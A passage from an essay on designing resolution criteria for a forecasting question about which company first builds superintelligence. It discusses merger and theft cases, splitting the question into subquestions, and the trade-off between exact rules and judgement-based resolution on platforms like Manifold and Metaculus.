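| Alder and Birch merge before verification | Birch | The answer names a company that no longer exists separately |

The conflict in the fourth version is a drafting mistake. Suppose the collective costs $20,000 a task in May, and a year later falling prices bring this down to $10,000. It would then qualify, but its date would still be May of the first year, because the tested version already existed then. It could therefore beat a rival that met the cost limit months before it did. A system's date should be no earlier than the day it meets the limit.

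The merger rule has a gap too. If Alder and Birch had trained the model jointly before merging, as SpaceX and Cursor did, and managers at both companies had approved the training run, the winner could depend on who signed last.

An author could publish this table in the fine print and then look for a seventh case that breaks the wording. Traders who notice one may not report it. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that asking a market's author about an unclear case makes the answer public. A trader can make more money by guessing the answer and keeping quiet.

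One way around this is to pay people to find flaws. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reported in 2021 that Polymarket was offering bounties of hundreds of dollars. Another market, Augur, let traders bet that a question would turn out to be invalid, so a high price on that outcome was a warning to everyone else. But scammers had profited from an older version of Augur by deliberately creating invalid questions.

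### Five questions instead of one

The sample question resolves to Birch in all six versions, even though a thief steals Birch's model in one and Birch merges with Alder in another. A single price for Birch would not show these differences.

Metaculus recommends splitting a question that a clairvoyant couldn't answer. For example, a writer who wants to know whether the United States will decline as a world power could ask whether it will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050. Another question could be about whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. The question about superintelligence could become five:

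| Question | As first told | After the theft | Agents pass as a collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system first passed the test? | Third successor | Third successor | The collective |
| Who trained the base model at the start of its lineage? | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| Who last trained or modified it? | The second successor, an AI | The second successor, an AI | Birch |
| Who operated it? | Birch | The thief | Birch |
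| Who first recognised what it could do? | Birch, if its staff noticed first | Probably the thief | Birch, if its staff noticed first |

The second question should ask about the start of the lineage. If the first successor trained the second from scratch, the third has none of Alder's weights, and "Who trained its base model?" might have no good answer.

The single question could understate Alder's role. Suppose forecasts on it gave Birch a 60% chance and Alder 5%. Forecasts on the five questions might give a 70% chance that the lineage starts with Alder's model but only a 2% chance that Alder operates the system.

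There is some evidence that carefully chosen smaller questions are more informative. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

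That comparison favours the new questions, because the researchers designed them to be informative about extinction, while most of the popular ones were written for other purposes. It also doesn't test splitting one event into parts. Bosse and colleagues came closer to testing this when they had an AI forecaster break questions into subquestions before answering. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, improved modestly from 0.141 to 0.132, but the forecaster still gave a single answer to each original question.

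Splitting also has drawbacks. The last four questions depend on the first, and Metaculus advises against linking questions because people can misunderstand criteria they have to look up elsewhere. If the panel wrongly picked Cedar's system, the other four answers would all be about the wrong system. The draft market on corrigibility in *Request for comments on AI related prediction market ideas* has the same weakness, because it relies on a separate Metaculus question to identify the first AGI.

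Separate forecasts also don't give the chance that two answers are both true. If there is a 70% chance that the lineage starts with Alder's model and a 45% chance that Birch operates the system, the chance of both could be anything from 15% to 45%. A reader who wanted that figure would need a sixth question.

Each question would probably attract few forecasters. Metaculus can put related questions on one page, but it scores each one separately and nobody has to answer them all. In June 2026, Metaculus' question on who will develop the first AGI had 78 forecasters. If each answered two of the five questions, each question would have about 31 forecasters on average. Gil warns that extra questions dilute forecasters' attention, though answering two similar questions may take little more work than answering one. McCaslin and colleagues describe their method as very labour-intensive.

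Using five questions would also leave readers without a single answer to quote. The Information could report in one sentence that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. With five questions, each company could quote whichever one it was winning. For example, Alder could advertise that its base model would probably lead to superintelligence, while Birch could advertise that it would probably run the superintelligence.

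### Exact rules or good faith

Forecasters disagree about how much of a question to leave to judgement. The main argument for exact wording is that people should forecast events, not the resolver's opinions. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, a robotaxi company, will "expand" to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could be months apart. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" among terms that can have many meanings.

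The essay on ambiguity describes a 2022 Manifold market on how much of a day would pass before someone used a red button to take down LessWrong's homepage. Someone pressed the button within a few hours, but only because a bug let unauthorised users do so. The market's organiser decided this didn't count, and the price moved against anyone who had bet on an early time. The essay argues that if hedge funds traded in a vague market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons, they would mostly research the sympathies of the market's author.

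But exact rules can resolve a question against its intent. A reply to the essay describes a Kalshi market on student debt forgiveness that required a law or an executive order. The government forgave debt by another route, and traders who had predicted forgiveness lost money. Gil describes a similar market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. The launch happened, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which wouldn't give it, so the market resolved No. Such losses are common enough that traders have a slang word, "rulescuck", for someone who makes a good bet and loses on a technicality, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The sample question could fail as the missile market did, since a superintelligence doesn't count unless the panel can test it.

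Manifold started from the opposite position. James, one of its founders, compared sites that insist on objective criteria to a drunk who searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that putting one person in charge makes resolution much simpler. In return, Manifold expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets (*Guidance for running a market*). Its moderators leave a creator's decision alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on one reading, or the market resolves N/A.

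Some authors combine the two approaches. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi Mowshowitz promises to correct a market's description if it doesn't match the question's clear intent, but says that anyone who bets on an unclear point that nobody has raised does so at their own risk. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) predict that by the end of 2029 an AI will be able to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They let one mathematician, Daniel Litt, judge the quality, but set an exact limit of $100,000 of computing per paper.

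*Systematizing epistemics* compares the choice to accounting standards, which rely more on detailed rules in America and more on principles internationally. Forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers want the answer to match the question's purpose. The essay suggests that intent should decide the answer only when the wording is ambiguous. A commenter objected that people can disagree about whether wording is clear, and that a flexible approach is hard to use outside a small group of like-minded people.

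That objection is especially strong for a question about superintelligence, because the companies and traders involved could have a lot of money at stake and wouldn't be like-minded. Even a Manifold engineer, replying to the essay on ambiguity, agreed that subjective resolution works for bets among friends but is bad for questions with a larger audience.

Still, the sample question doesn't need the same precision everywhere. Its rules for mergers and thefts should be precise, because an author can decide them today and companies will fight over anything left open. The test is more likely to go out of date before 2050, so the panel needs some freedom to replace it. The rules could allow a replacement only before any developer has submitted a system, to stop the panel from choosing a test that suits a particular company.
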